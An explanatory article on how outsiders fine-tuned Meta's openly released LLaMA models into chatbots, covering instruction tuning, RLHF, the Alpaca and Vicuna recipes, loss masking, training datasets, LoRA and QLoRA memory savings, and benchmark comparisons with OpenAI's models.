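# Has fine-tuning Meta's openly released LLaMA models closed the gap with proprietary chat models, and at what cost?

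## What did Meta release, and what did it have to match?

LLaMA (Large Language Model Meta AI) is a set of four language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour comes from its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI had launched the chatbot ChatGPT three months before LLaMA, without releasing its weights. Meta gave LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and about a week later anyone could download them. Outsiders soon began retraining the models, hoping to get something close to ChatGPT for very little money. Whether they succeeded depends partly on what LLaMA could already do and partly on how one measures the gap.

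### From continuing text to answering requests

Most of the work of making a language model goes into pretraining. Developers cut an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and run it through the model. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text with tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, training lowers the loss

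L = −[log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + log p(t₃ | t₁, t₂) + …]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the true token after seeing the ones before it. To write, the model draws a token from its own predictions, adds it to the text and repeats. A model with this training and no other is a base model.

Nothing in that loss rewards answering a question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model. When given a short Python program and asked what the list C was for, GPT-3 wrote four options, lettered A to D, but no answer. This is a sensible continuation, since questions about short programs often appear on exams. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, likewise said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 continues a prompt as if it were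 text on some random webpage.

Ouyang and colleagues chose that prompt to make a point, and they add that GPT-3 answers it about half the time. So a base model can answer questions, but not reliably. People who used base models learned to write the opening of a document that would continue with the text they wanted. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) did this in *LLaMA*, the paper that introduced the models. To get a recommendation letter for someone applying to be a dragon feeder, they typed a line introducing the letter, and the largest LLaMA wrote it.

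Instruction tuning makes the trick unnecessary. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a much smaller, chosen dataset, and in instruction tuning that dataset consists of requests paired with good answers. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, a large comparison of tuned LLaMA models, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) use the same loss as in pretraining but count only the tokens of the answer. The model still predicts the next token, but the text it learns to predict is now always a reply to a request.

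Preference training usually comes afterwards and relies on people being able to pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write a good one. Ouyang and colleagues combined the two methods to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and began with instruction tuning on roughly 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several answers from best to worst. A separate reward model learned from these rankings to give higher scores to answers people preferred. InstructGPT then generated answers to 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

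The contractors preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size, 175 billion parameters, 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. They were judging only how well each model handled the requests of OpenAI's customers, so their preference doesn't show that the smaller model knew as much. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says the procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The tuning used less than 2% of the computing and data of pretraining, so OpenAI thought it had limited power to teach the model anything new.

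If that is right, turning a LLaMA base model into a chatbot should be cheap, because the model already has most of the ability from pretraining. But the chatbot should also inherit the base model's limits, however polished its replies are. Much of the later argument over imitation models is about this.

### The release and the leak

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced four models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta trained the two smaller models on 1.0 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion, all from publicly available sources. Web pages made up 82% of the training mixture, and the rest was code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and answers from Stack Exchange.

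Meta trained its small models on an unusually large amount of text. An influential rule at the time specified how to divide a fixed training budget between a bigger model and more text. For a model with 10 billion parameters, it recommended about 200 billion tokens. Touvron and colleagues pointed out that this rule doesn't account for the computing needed to run the model afterwards, which is lower for a small model. So they trained on far more than the recommended amount, and the 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the parameters. It also ran on a single graphics card, which mattered at least as much as the scores to people without a data centre.

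None of the four models was a chatbot. Touvron and colleagues tried only one brief round of instruction tuning on the largest model, mainly as an experiment, and its score on a broad knowledge test rose from 63.4% to 68.9%.

Meta said it was "publicly releasing" LLaMA, but it licensed the model only for noncommercial research and decided case by case who got access. Someone posted a torrent of the model on the forum 4chan on 3 March, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, and copies spread. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* that Meta would continue its open research despite the leak.

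An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and retrain, whatever uses its licence permits. By that definition, the leak made LLaMA open-weight more than the release did. Outsiders can use a proprietary model only through its owner's service, and the owner can correct, restrict or withdraw it. Nobody can do this to weights that thousands of people have already copied. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley made this complaint to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in a US Senate letter (2023). They also noted that ChatGPT refused to write a message from a supposed son begging for money, while LLaMA wrote it. This is to be expected of a base model, which has not been trained to refuse requests.

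### The generations after LLaMA

Meta released more models after the first LLaMA, and starting with Llama 2 it published its own chat-tuned versions alongside the base models.

| Generation | Released | Parameters | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion | Base models for researchers |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7, 13 and 70 billion | Meta's own chat versions |
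| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 8 and 70 billion | About 15 trillion training tokens |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8, 70 and 405 billion | A far larger top model |
| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | 1, 3, 11 and 90 billion | Image input in the two larger models |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2024 | 70 billion | A tuned model for dialogue in eight languages |
| Llama 4 (Scout, Maverick) | April 2025 | 17 billion active in each | Mixture of experts |

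The Llama 4 models in the last row use a mixture-of-experts design, which Abdulla, Zubiaga and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evolution of Meta's LLaMA Models and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. In this design, a layer holds many smaller "experts" instead of one large block of weights, 16 in Scout and 128 in Maverick, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Each model therefore has many more parameters than the 17 billion it uses for any one token.

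The growth in training text matters as much as the growth in size. Llama 2 was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 on more than seven times that. Anyone who fine-tuned a Llama model in 2024 started from a much stronger base than anyone who did so in March 2023, so some of what looks like progress in fine-tuning is progress in pretraining.

Llama 4 is the last Llama model so far. In August 2026, the model list on Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* page for developers showed no later Llama, only newer models under the name Muse. Meta still released open weights that month, publishing those of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*).

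### The models to match

The early LLaMA projects compared their models with three from OpenAI. The oldest, text-davinci-003, was an instruction-following model in the GPT-3.5 series. It came out in November 2022, and developers paid to use it through OpenAI's API. ChatGPT, also built on GPT-3.5 (AIwire, 2023), opened to the public at the end of that month. GPT-4, a considerably stronger model, followed on 14 March 2023, eleven days after the LLaMA torrent appeared.

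So the model to match changed almost as soon as teams could start trying to match it. The name "ChatGPT" also became ambiguous. Paying users of ChatGPT could choose GPT-4 from the day it was released, but researchers who compared their models with "ChatGPT" in 2023 generally meant the GPT-3.5 version. A team could truthfully report that it had nearly matched ChatGPT while its model was still far behind GPT-4, the best model OpenAI was selling.

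### How to measure the distance

Three benchmarks come up often. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. GSM8K consists of school math word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. HumanEval tests coding. The model gets the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, and its code counts as correct only if it passes a set of tests.

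Touvron and colleagues reported these scores, in per cent, for LLaMA before any fine-tuning:

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 11.0 | 10.5 |
| LLaMA 13B | 46.9 | 17.8 | 15.8 |
| LLaMA 33B | 57.8 | 35.6 | 21.7 |
| LLaMA 65B | 63.4 | 50.9 | 23.7 |

The smallest model, the one most people could afford to retrain, scored only ten points above guessing on MMLU and got nearly nine in ten of the school problems wrong.

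These scores depend on the test conditions. The 65-billion-parameter model scored 50.9% on GSM8K with one attempt at each problem, but 69.7% when Touvron and colleagues took its most common answer from 100 attempts. On HumanEval, it solved 23.7% of the tasks with one attempt and produced at least one correct program for 79.3% with 100 attempts. Wang and colleagues measured 42.3% on MMLU for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, compared with 46.9% in the table, because they left out the five solved examples that Touvron and colleagues had put before each question. A tuned model can therefore appear to gain on a rival because it was tested under more generous conditions.

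Benchmarks with fixed answers also miss a lot of what people want from a chatbot, such as a readable explanation or a decent letter. To measure this, researchers use head-to-head comparisons, in which two models answer the same request and a person or another model picks the better answer. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, and 50% means parity. AlpacaEval, a common test of this type, uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 requests with those of text-davinci-003.

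With many models, it is convenient to turn the results of such contests into a single scale. Chat leaderboards borrowed one from chess, the Elo rating. If model A has the rating R_A and model B the rating R_B, the expected score of A against B is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Equal ratings give an expected score, E_A, of 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, or about 64 wins in 100 if there are no ties, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91. After each contest the rating changes by K × (S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets how fast ratings move. With K at 32, a model that beats an opponent rated 200 points higher gains about 24 points, while the favourite would have gained about 8 for winning. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and they describe what a certain group of judges preferred on a certain set of requests. Like win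 rates, they don't measure knowledge.

None of these numbers shows by itself how much fine-tuning achieved, because a tuned model keeps whatever its base model could already do. A better measure for that purpose is the share of the gap closed:

share = (fine-tuned score − base score) / (proprietary score − base score)

Suppose a base model scores 40 on a knowledge test, its fine-tuned version scores 55, and the proprietary model scores 70. Fine-tuning has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, closing half the gap. The tuned model's score is also 79% of the proprietary model's, which sounds much better, but the base model's score was already 57% of it. If the same three models score 20, 22 and 60 on a coding test, fine-tuning has gained 2 of a possible 40 points, closing 5% of the gap. Both results are true of the same model, so a company can choose which one to put in a press release.

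In published experiments, the share of the gap that fine-tuning closed also varied by benchmark. The brief tuning experiment by Touvron and colleagues closed 39% of the MMLU gap between their largest model and OpenAI's code-davinci-002, which scored 77.4%. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on 100,000 examples with step-by-step solutions. Its GSM8K score rose from 14.5% to 40.0%, but its HumanEval score (with ten attempts per task) fell from 28.6% to 23.7%. The same training run therefore narrowed the gap with any stronger proprietary model in mathematics and widened it in code. No share can be calculated for the open-ended requests in AlpacaEval, because Wang and colleagues did not run the untuned LLaMA on it, as that model followed instructions too poorly. The fine-tuned model won only 6% of its comparisons there.

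## How did LLaMA become a chatbot for a few hundred dollars?

To turn a LLaMA base model into a chatbot, a team needs rented computers and a large set of requests with good answers. In early 2023 the answers were hard to get. OpenAI had paid contractors for them for InstructGPT, but university groups can rarely afford that. In March 2023 two academic projects used answers from OpenAI's own models instead. Stanford's Alpaca team bought them through the API. Vicuna, built by a group from five universities, used conversations that people had held with ChatGPT and posted online. Researchers call it imitation, or distillation, when a student model learns from a stronger teacher model's answers.

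### Getting a model to write the exercises

Alpaca's recipe came from Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*. (The same Yizhong Wang later led the comparison of tuned LLaMA models with Ivison.) They wanted instruction data without paying people to write it, so they had GPT-3 produce both the requests and the answers. They and their labmates first wrote 175 tasks by hand, each with one solved example. Then a program ran this loop:

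1. Pick eight tasks from the pool, six by people and two by GPT-3, and list them under the line "Come up with a series of tasks". GPT-3 continues the list with new tasks.
2. Ask GPT-3 whether each new task is a classification task, meaning one with a few fixed answers such as "positive" and "negative".
3. Have GPT-3 write an input for the task and then the answer. For classification tasks, reverse the order, so that GPT-3 starts from an answer and writes an input to match. Otherwise it tends to favour one answer, for example by writing mostly correct sentences for a task about spotting grammatical errors.
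4. Throw out tasks that are malformed, that mention things like images, or whose wording overlaps too much with a task already in the pool. Add the rest to the pool.

The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 solved examples for about $600. That paid for around 30 million tokens at OpenAI's price at the time of $0.02 per 1,000.

Much of this data was wrong. One author checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions made sense, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the data still raised its score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, just short of text-davinci-001, an early InstructGPT model, which scored 40.8. The score measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 had mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and had not stopped when it should. Even faulty examples can help correct this,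 since most had the right format.

Up to this point, GPT-3 had been trained on its own output. Wang, Kordi and colleagues then kept the requests but had text-davinci-003, a much better model, rewrite the answers. GPT-3 did 10% better in human evaluations after training on the new answers.

### Alpaca

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues presented *Alpaca* on 13 March, 17 days after Meta announced LLaMA. They kept the 175 seed tasks and had text-davinci-003 write everything else. According to the project's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, they cut costs by requesting 20 new tasks per call, dropping the classification step, and generating one solved example per task instead of two or three. This produced 52,002 examples for less than $500, or less than a cent each.

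Every example has an instruction and an answer, and about 40% also have an input, such as an article to summarise. Simon Willison noted on his weblog that the whole set fits in a 21.7-megabyte file. The dataset's description, tatsu-lab's *Alpaca Instruction Following Dataset*, warns that some of the instructions may have no good answer.

The team put each request into a fixed template that begins by announcing an instruction and ends with a heading for the response. As in earlier prompting, the template is the opening of a document for the model to continue, but now the model is trained on 52,000 examples with much the same opening. The team went through the data three times in batches of 128 examples, adjusting the weights about 1,200 times. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this took three hours on eight A100s, Nvidia processors made for data centres, and cost less than $100.

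Most of the money therefore went on the answers, and results from Wang, Ivison and colleagues suggest how much this helped. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on the Self-Instruct data and, separately, on Alpaca's. The Self-Instruct data lowered the model's MMLU score from 42.3% to 30.4%, while Alpaca's raised it to 45.0%. Both datasets grew from the same 175 tasks, and Alpaca's better teacher model is probably the main reason for the difference. It may not be the only reason, because the Alpaca team also changed the prompts.

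The cost of under $600 doesn't include the team's time. Five PhD students and three faculty members completed the project in less than two months, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023).

### Vicuna

Alpaca's answers average only 65 tokens, and each example stops after one request and one answer, but people who use a chatbot ask follow-up questions. For *Vicuna* (2023), published on 30 March, LMSYS downloaded about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations, with plenty of follow-up questions, from ShareGPT, a website where users could post them. Users had written the requests and ChatGPT had answered them, so LMSYS had to pay for neither.

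LMSYS cleaned the conversations by converting the web pages back into markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and lists, and removing inappropriate or low-quality conversations. The team then split long conversations to fit the model's context, the maximum number of tokens it handles at once. Alpaca's limit in training was 512 tokens, which leaves little room for follow-up questions because a single ChatGPT answer often runs to several hundred. LMSYS raised the limit to 2,048.

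A longer context takes much more memory, because training has to keep intermediate results for every token. LMSYS reduced memory use with gradient checkpointing and FlashAttention. Gradient checkpointing discards many of these results and recomputes them when training needs them again. FlashAttention computes attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones, in small blocks, so it never has to store the full table of token pairs.

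The other problem was price, because the dataset was about 40 times larger than Alpaca's. Training the 13-billion-parameter model would have cost around $1,000 at the normal cloud rate. Cloud companies also rent out spare machines at a discount, but can take them back at any moment. LMSYS used these "spot" machines with SkyPilot, a tool that restarts an interrupted job, in another location if necessary. This cut the cost to about $300. Training took about a day on eight A100s, so LMSYS paid roughly $1.60 an hour for each A100 instead of $5.

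| | Alpaca 7B | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers | under $500 | no charge listed | no charge listed |
| Training, as paid | under $100 | about $140 | about $300 |
| Training without spot machines | under $100 | about $500 | about $1,000 |
| Meta's pretraining of the base model | 82,000 GPU-hours | 82,000 GPU-hours | 135,000 GPU-hours |

(A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.)

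The recipe was easy to reuse. Two weeks after Llama 2 came out, Vicuna's creators published a version for it in SkyPilot's *Train Your Own Vicuna on Llama-2*, and training again cost about $300. Besides the ShareGPT conversations, the training data includes some hard-coded questions about the model's identity, presumably because a model trained only on ChatGPT's answers is likely to call itself ChatGPT.

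LMSYS also kept adding data, and by June it had 125,000 conversations, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). These came to 370 million tokens, compared with 4.4 million for Alpaca. The longest training run took about two days.

### Which tokens count

A ShareGPT conversation contains the user's messages as well as ChatGPT's. To count only the answers, developers multiply each term of the pretraining loss by a mask m:

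L = −[m₁ log p(t₁) + m₂ log p(t₂ | t₁) + m₃ log p(t₃ | t₁, t₂) + …]

The mask is 1 for tokens in the assistant's answers and 0 for all others.

Suppose a user writes "Name a llama's relative" and the assistant answers "The alpaca". The user then asks "Where from?" and the assistant answers "Mostly Peru". Treat each word as one token, and add an end marker after each answer. That makes twelve tokens, leaving aside the markers that show who is speaking, which have a mask of 0. The six tokens in the user's messages also have a mask of 0. The other six count, and with some made-up probabilities the loss looks like this:

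| Counted token | What the model has seen before it | p | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | First request | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| alpaca | First request, "The" | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| End marker | First request, "The alpaca" | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Mostly | First request and answer, second request | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Peru | All of that, "Mostly" | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| End marker | All of that, "Mostly Peru" | 0.90 | 0.11 |

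The loss is the sum of the last column, 4.02, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Predicting "llama's" doesn't count toward the loss, but the model still uses that word to predict "alpaca". The first answer counts toward the loss and also serves as context for the second, so one pass through the conversation trains the model on both answers. The end markers teach the model to stop, which untuned GPT-3 had failed to do.

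Masking is still standard practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it on the grounds that counting the prompt wastes training signal and can lead a model to memorise prompts. But it may not be the best choice. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) replaced the mask's zeros and ones with weights in between, trying 35 combinations on each of 15 pairings of a base model with a dataset. The usual mask never gave the best average score, and the best weights beat it by 6.55% on average.

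That figure is probably too high, because Chatterjee and colleagues chose the best weights using the same benchmarks on which they reported the gain. In more than half of the pairings, the gain was below 3%. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) reports an even smaller difference. A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters scored 39.4 when the training loss included the prompts and 38.7 when it didn't. So the mask seems to be a reasonable convention that lowers performance slightly.

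### Answers written by people

Some teams had people write the answers. The software company Databricks asked its 5,000 employees to write questions and answers, summaries and short creative pieces, and turned the task into a game, according to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). They produced 15,000 pairs for its Dolly 2.0 model. The company had trained the first Dolly on output from OpenAI, whose terms ruled out commercial use. Dolly 2.0 was not a LLaMA model, but other teams could use its data to fine-tune one. Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, admitted that the writers were mostly male employees of a tech company and that very few were doctors or musicians.

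Open Assistant relied on volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people completed over 625,000 small tasks, such as writing a message, labelling one or ranking several replies. They produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Volunteers liked writing opening requests so much that the organisers had to choose by lottery which ones would get replies. Of the 66,497 conversations in the full dataset, 52,159 contained only the opening request. Good answers take more work, and volunteers often had to look things up before writing one. ShareGPT avoided this problem because people wrote the requests and a machine wrote the answers.

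Wang, Ivison and colleagues compared the main public datasets of 2023. Their ShareGPT figures come from a copy that others compiled, because LMSYS did not release its own. Lengths are in tokens.

| Dataset | Who wrote the answers | Examples | Average turns | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Databricks employees | 15,011 | 1.0 | 91 |
| Open Assistant | Volunteers | 34,795 | 1.6 | 213 |
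| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 82,439 | 1.0 | 29 |
| Unnatural Instructions | text-davinci-002 | 68,478 | 1.0 | 24 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 52,002 | 1.0 | 65 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 52,002 | 1.0 | 162 |
| Baize | ChatGPT, in conversation with itself | 210,311 | 3.1 | 53 |
| ShareGPT | Mostly ChatGPT | 168,864 | 3.2 | 358 |

They also tested collections such as Flan V2 and SuperNI, which researchers had built from older language-processing datasets. The answers in these collections average fewer than 40 tokens.

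The datasets written by people are smaller, but their answers can be longer. Open Assistant's volunteers wrote more than three times as much per answer as text-davinci-003 did for Alpaca. They also seem to have written well, since the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA won 58% of its AlpacaEval comparisons after training on Open Assistant and only 22% after training on Alpaca. It did best with ShareGPT, at 71%. But GPT-4 judged the comparisons and strongly favors long answers, so some of these differences may come from length alone.

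Price is harder to compare, because Databricks used employees and Open Assistant used volunteers. The Vicuna team's later spending gives a rough guide. It paid people, mostly graduate students, $20 to judge chatbots' answers to 20 questions, or about $35 an hour. Judging the answers to one question therefore cost $1, about a hundred times what the Alpaca team paid for a complete example. At that hourly rate, paying people to write Alpaca's 52,000 answers would have cost about $150,000 if each answer took five minutes.

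### Why the copied answers were so cheap

The Alpaca team could pay a cent per example because OpenAI had already paid to build the teacher model and could spread that cost over all its customers, who paid only the listed price per token. LMSYS paid nothing for its training answers because ShareGPT's users had already obtained them.

This only works if the teacher model is good enough. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people were once the only source of good enough answers, but that this changed quickly as models improved. In the course slides *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, Lambert argues that model-written training data only worked once models of GPT-4's class arrived.

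Lambert's claim seems too strong, since text-davinci-003's answers did get LLaMA to follow instructions. But GPT4-Alpaca, which pairs Alpaca's instructions with GPT-4's answers, partly supports it. Training on Alpaca's data lowered the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's GSM8K score from 14.5% to 9.5%, while training on GPT4-Alpaca raised it to 16.5%.

Meta had paid for the other expensive part, pretraining. Fine-tuning Alpaca took three hours on eight processors, or 24 GPU-hours, while pretraining the LLaMA model it was built on took about 82,000. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the Stanford researchers, told The Stanford Daily that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA and that the base model was "still a key bottleneck". Databricks' *Hello Dolly* (2023) seems to be evidence against this, since the company got surprisingly ChatGPT-like behaviour from an open model that was already years old.

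A weak base model may learn to answer like a chatbot and still get the answers wrong. Wang, Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned four base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same mix of instruction data and averaged each model's scores on six tests. OPT, an earlier Meta model pretrained on 180 billion tokens, averaged 22.2, and Pythia, pretrained on 300 billion, averaged 26.2. LLaMA, pretrained on a trillion tokens, averaged 38.3, and Llama 2, pretrained on two trillion, averaged 45.7.

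## How did fine-tuning come to fit on a single graphics card?

The Alpaca team used eight data-centre processors to fine-tune the smallest LLaMA model. The largest has 65 billion parameters, nine times as many, and ordinary fine-tuning of it takes more than 780 GB of memory, according to *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023). An A100 data-centre processor has at most 80 GB, and a high-end gaming card has about 24 GB. The method that *QLoRA* introduced in May 2023 reduced the requirement to less than 48 GB, so the model could be fine-tuned on a single professional card.

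### What fills the memory

The 780 GB comes to 12 bytes for each of the 65 billion parameters. The weight takes two bytes, or 16 bits. Its gradient, a number giving the direction and size of the change that would lower the loss, takes another two. The other eight store two running averages kept by Adam, the usual optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights). One is an average of the weight's recent gradients and the other of their squares, at four bytes each. So the weights account for only a sixth of the total. At 12 bytes per parameter, even the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA needs 84 GB, slightly more than one A100 has, plus memory for the intermediate results of processing the text.

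A team with several cards can divide the memory load among them. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) count 16 bytes per parameter, assuming four bytes each for weights and gradients. On that basis, a 7-billion-parameter model needs 112 GB on one card, or 14 GB on each of eight. A 70-billion-parameter model would still need 140 GB on each of the eight.

### Training a small correction

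Training needs gradients and running averages only for the weights it changes. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft used this in *LoRA* (2021). Their method, low-rank adaptation, freezes the whole model and trains a small set of new weights, called an adapter, alongside it.

A layer of a language model multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W. LoRA adds a second term to the output Y:

Y = XW + sXL₁L₂

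The matrices L₁ and L₂ make up the adapter, and s is a fixed number that scales its output. L₁ reduces the input to r numbers, where r is the adapter's rank, and L₂ expands them back to full width. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights, all frozen. At rank 8, L₁ is 4,096 by 8 and L₂ is 8 by 4,096, so there are 65,536 weights to train, or one for every 256 frozen ones.

The product of L₁ and L₂ is also a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so the adapter can shift every weight in W, but only in combinations of eight patterns. Hu and colleagues guessed that fine-tuning rarely needs more, and on their tasks a rank of one or two was enough even for GPT-3.

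Training starts with random numbers in L₁ and zeros in L₂, so the model at first behaves exactly like the base model. (If both started at zero, their gradients would always be zero and neither would change.) After training, developers can add sL₁L₂ to W and discard the adapter, so the model runs as fast as before. They can also keep adapters as separate files. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues' adapters took up 35 MB each, compared with 350 GB for a full copy of the model, so a hundred customised versions would take up 354 GB instead of 35 TB.

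LoRA also reduces the computing needed. For each weight matrix, ordinary training computes the output, passes the gradient back to earlier layers and works out the gradient of the matrix itself. These three steps take about the same amount of computing, and LoRA avoids nearly all of the last one. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, therefore estimates that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of the computing of full fine-tuning. In practice, the effect on training time varies. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3 about 30% faster with LoRA by their own token counts, while Biderman and colleagues, using a standard software library, found LoRA about 15% slower. Abdulla and colleagues describe a related method, LLaMA-Adapter, which tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA in under an hour on eight A100s, compared with three hours for Alpaca.

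Memory savings were the more dependable gain. LoRA cut the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, which is the size of the frozen weights at two bytes each. The largest LLaMA's frozen weights alone still take up 130 GB.

### Storing the frozen weights in four bits

QLoRA, short for quantized LoRA, shrinks those frozen weights to four bits each. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the method has to round every weight to one of 16 levels:

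1. Take a block of 64 weights and divide them all by the largest absolute value among them, so that they lie between −1 and 1. Keep that largest value as the block's scaling constant.
2. Replace each weight with the nearest of 16 fixed levels and store only the level's number.
3. Whenever the layer runs, look up the levels, multiply them by the constant and do the arithmetic in 16 bits.

If the largest weight in a block is 0.05, a weight of 0.012 is divided by 0.05 to give 0.24, rounded to the nearest level, 0.246, and converted back to 0.0123. If the block also contained an outlier of 0.5, the same weight would become 0.024 and round to zero. Small blocks limit the damage because an outlier reduces the precision of only the 63 other weights in its block.

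Dettmers and colleagues chose the levels to suit trained networks, whose weights mostly follow a bell curve around zero. Their format, 4-bit NormalFloat, has closely spaced levels near zero (0, 0.080, 0.161) and wider gaps at the ends (0.563, 0.723, 1), so that each level represents about the same number of weights. They fine-tuned all four LLaMA sizes on two datasets with LoRA and averaged the MMLU scores. The average was 53.1% with NormalFloat, 52.2% with an ordinary 4-bit format and 53.0% with the frozen weights left at 16 bits.

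The scaling constants take up space too. One 32-bit constant for every 64 weights adds 0.5 bits per weight. Double quantization compresses the constants in turn, storing each in eight bits, with one 32-bit constant for every 256 of them. The overhead falls to

8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per weight

which saves about 3 GB on the largest LLaMA. Its frozen weights now need roughly 34 GB.

Memory use also jumps when a batch contains a very long text, and a single jump can crash the run. To avoid this, paged optimizers move Adam's running averages to the computer's ordinary memory when the card fills up, and back when the optimizer needs them. Without paging, the 33-billion-parameter model doesn't quite fit on a 24 GB card.

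Earlier methods of compressing models worked for running them but failed during training. QLoRA avoids this problem by never updating the compressed weights. Gradients pass through these weights to the adapters, which stay in 16 bits and can learn to compensate for some of the rounding errors.

### Guanaco

Hu and colleagues had put adapters only on the attention matrices. When Dettmers and colleagues tried this on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with Alpaca's data, the result fell short of full fine-tuning. They matched full fine-tuning only after putting adapters on all the linear layers, which are the large weight matrices in the model's repeated blocks. These include the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. The extra adapters needed very little memory. In one 7-billion-parameter set-up, the compressed base model took 5,048 MB and the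 adapters took 26 MB.

Dettmers and colleagues then used QLoRA to train Guanaco, a family of chatbots, on conversations from Open Assistant. Open Assistant's volunteers had often written several replies to the same message, so the team kept only the top-ranked reply at each point, which left 9,209 examples. Unlike the Vicuna team, they computed the loss on the users' messages as well as the answers. The adapters had rank 64, and training ran for 1,875 steps of 16 examples, a little over three passes through the data.

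Fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter Guanaco took 24 hours on one 48 GB card, and the model reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on an 80-question test graded by GPT-4. The 33-billion-parameter version took less than 12 hours on a 24 GB consumer card. Alpaca, a ninth the size of the larger Guanaco, had also taken 24 GPU-hours, though on a different type of card and with about five times as many examples, most of them short.

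Dettmers and colleagues wrote that QLoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning, but they tested this directly only on smaller models. Full fine-tuning was too expensive for them to run at 33 and 65 billion parameters, and they acknowledged that they had not shown QLoRA could match it at those sizes.

### When adapters match full fine-tuning

Much of the team behind the earlier comparison of tuned LLaMA models ran the expensive version later that year. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on a mix of 326,000 examples, once in full and once with QLoRA, using the settings that Dettmers and colleagues had suggested. The scores are in per cent, with full fine-tuning first:

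| Llama 2 size | MMLU | GSM8K | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 50.4 / 48.8 | 34.0 / 20.5 | 73.9 / 56.1 |
| 13B | 55.4 / 54.6 | 46.0 / 36.0 | 78.9 / 65.6 |
| 70B | 67.3 / 67.4 | 73.0 / 64.5 | 86.6 / 78.6 |

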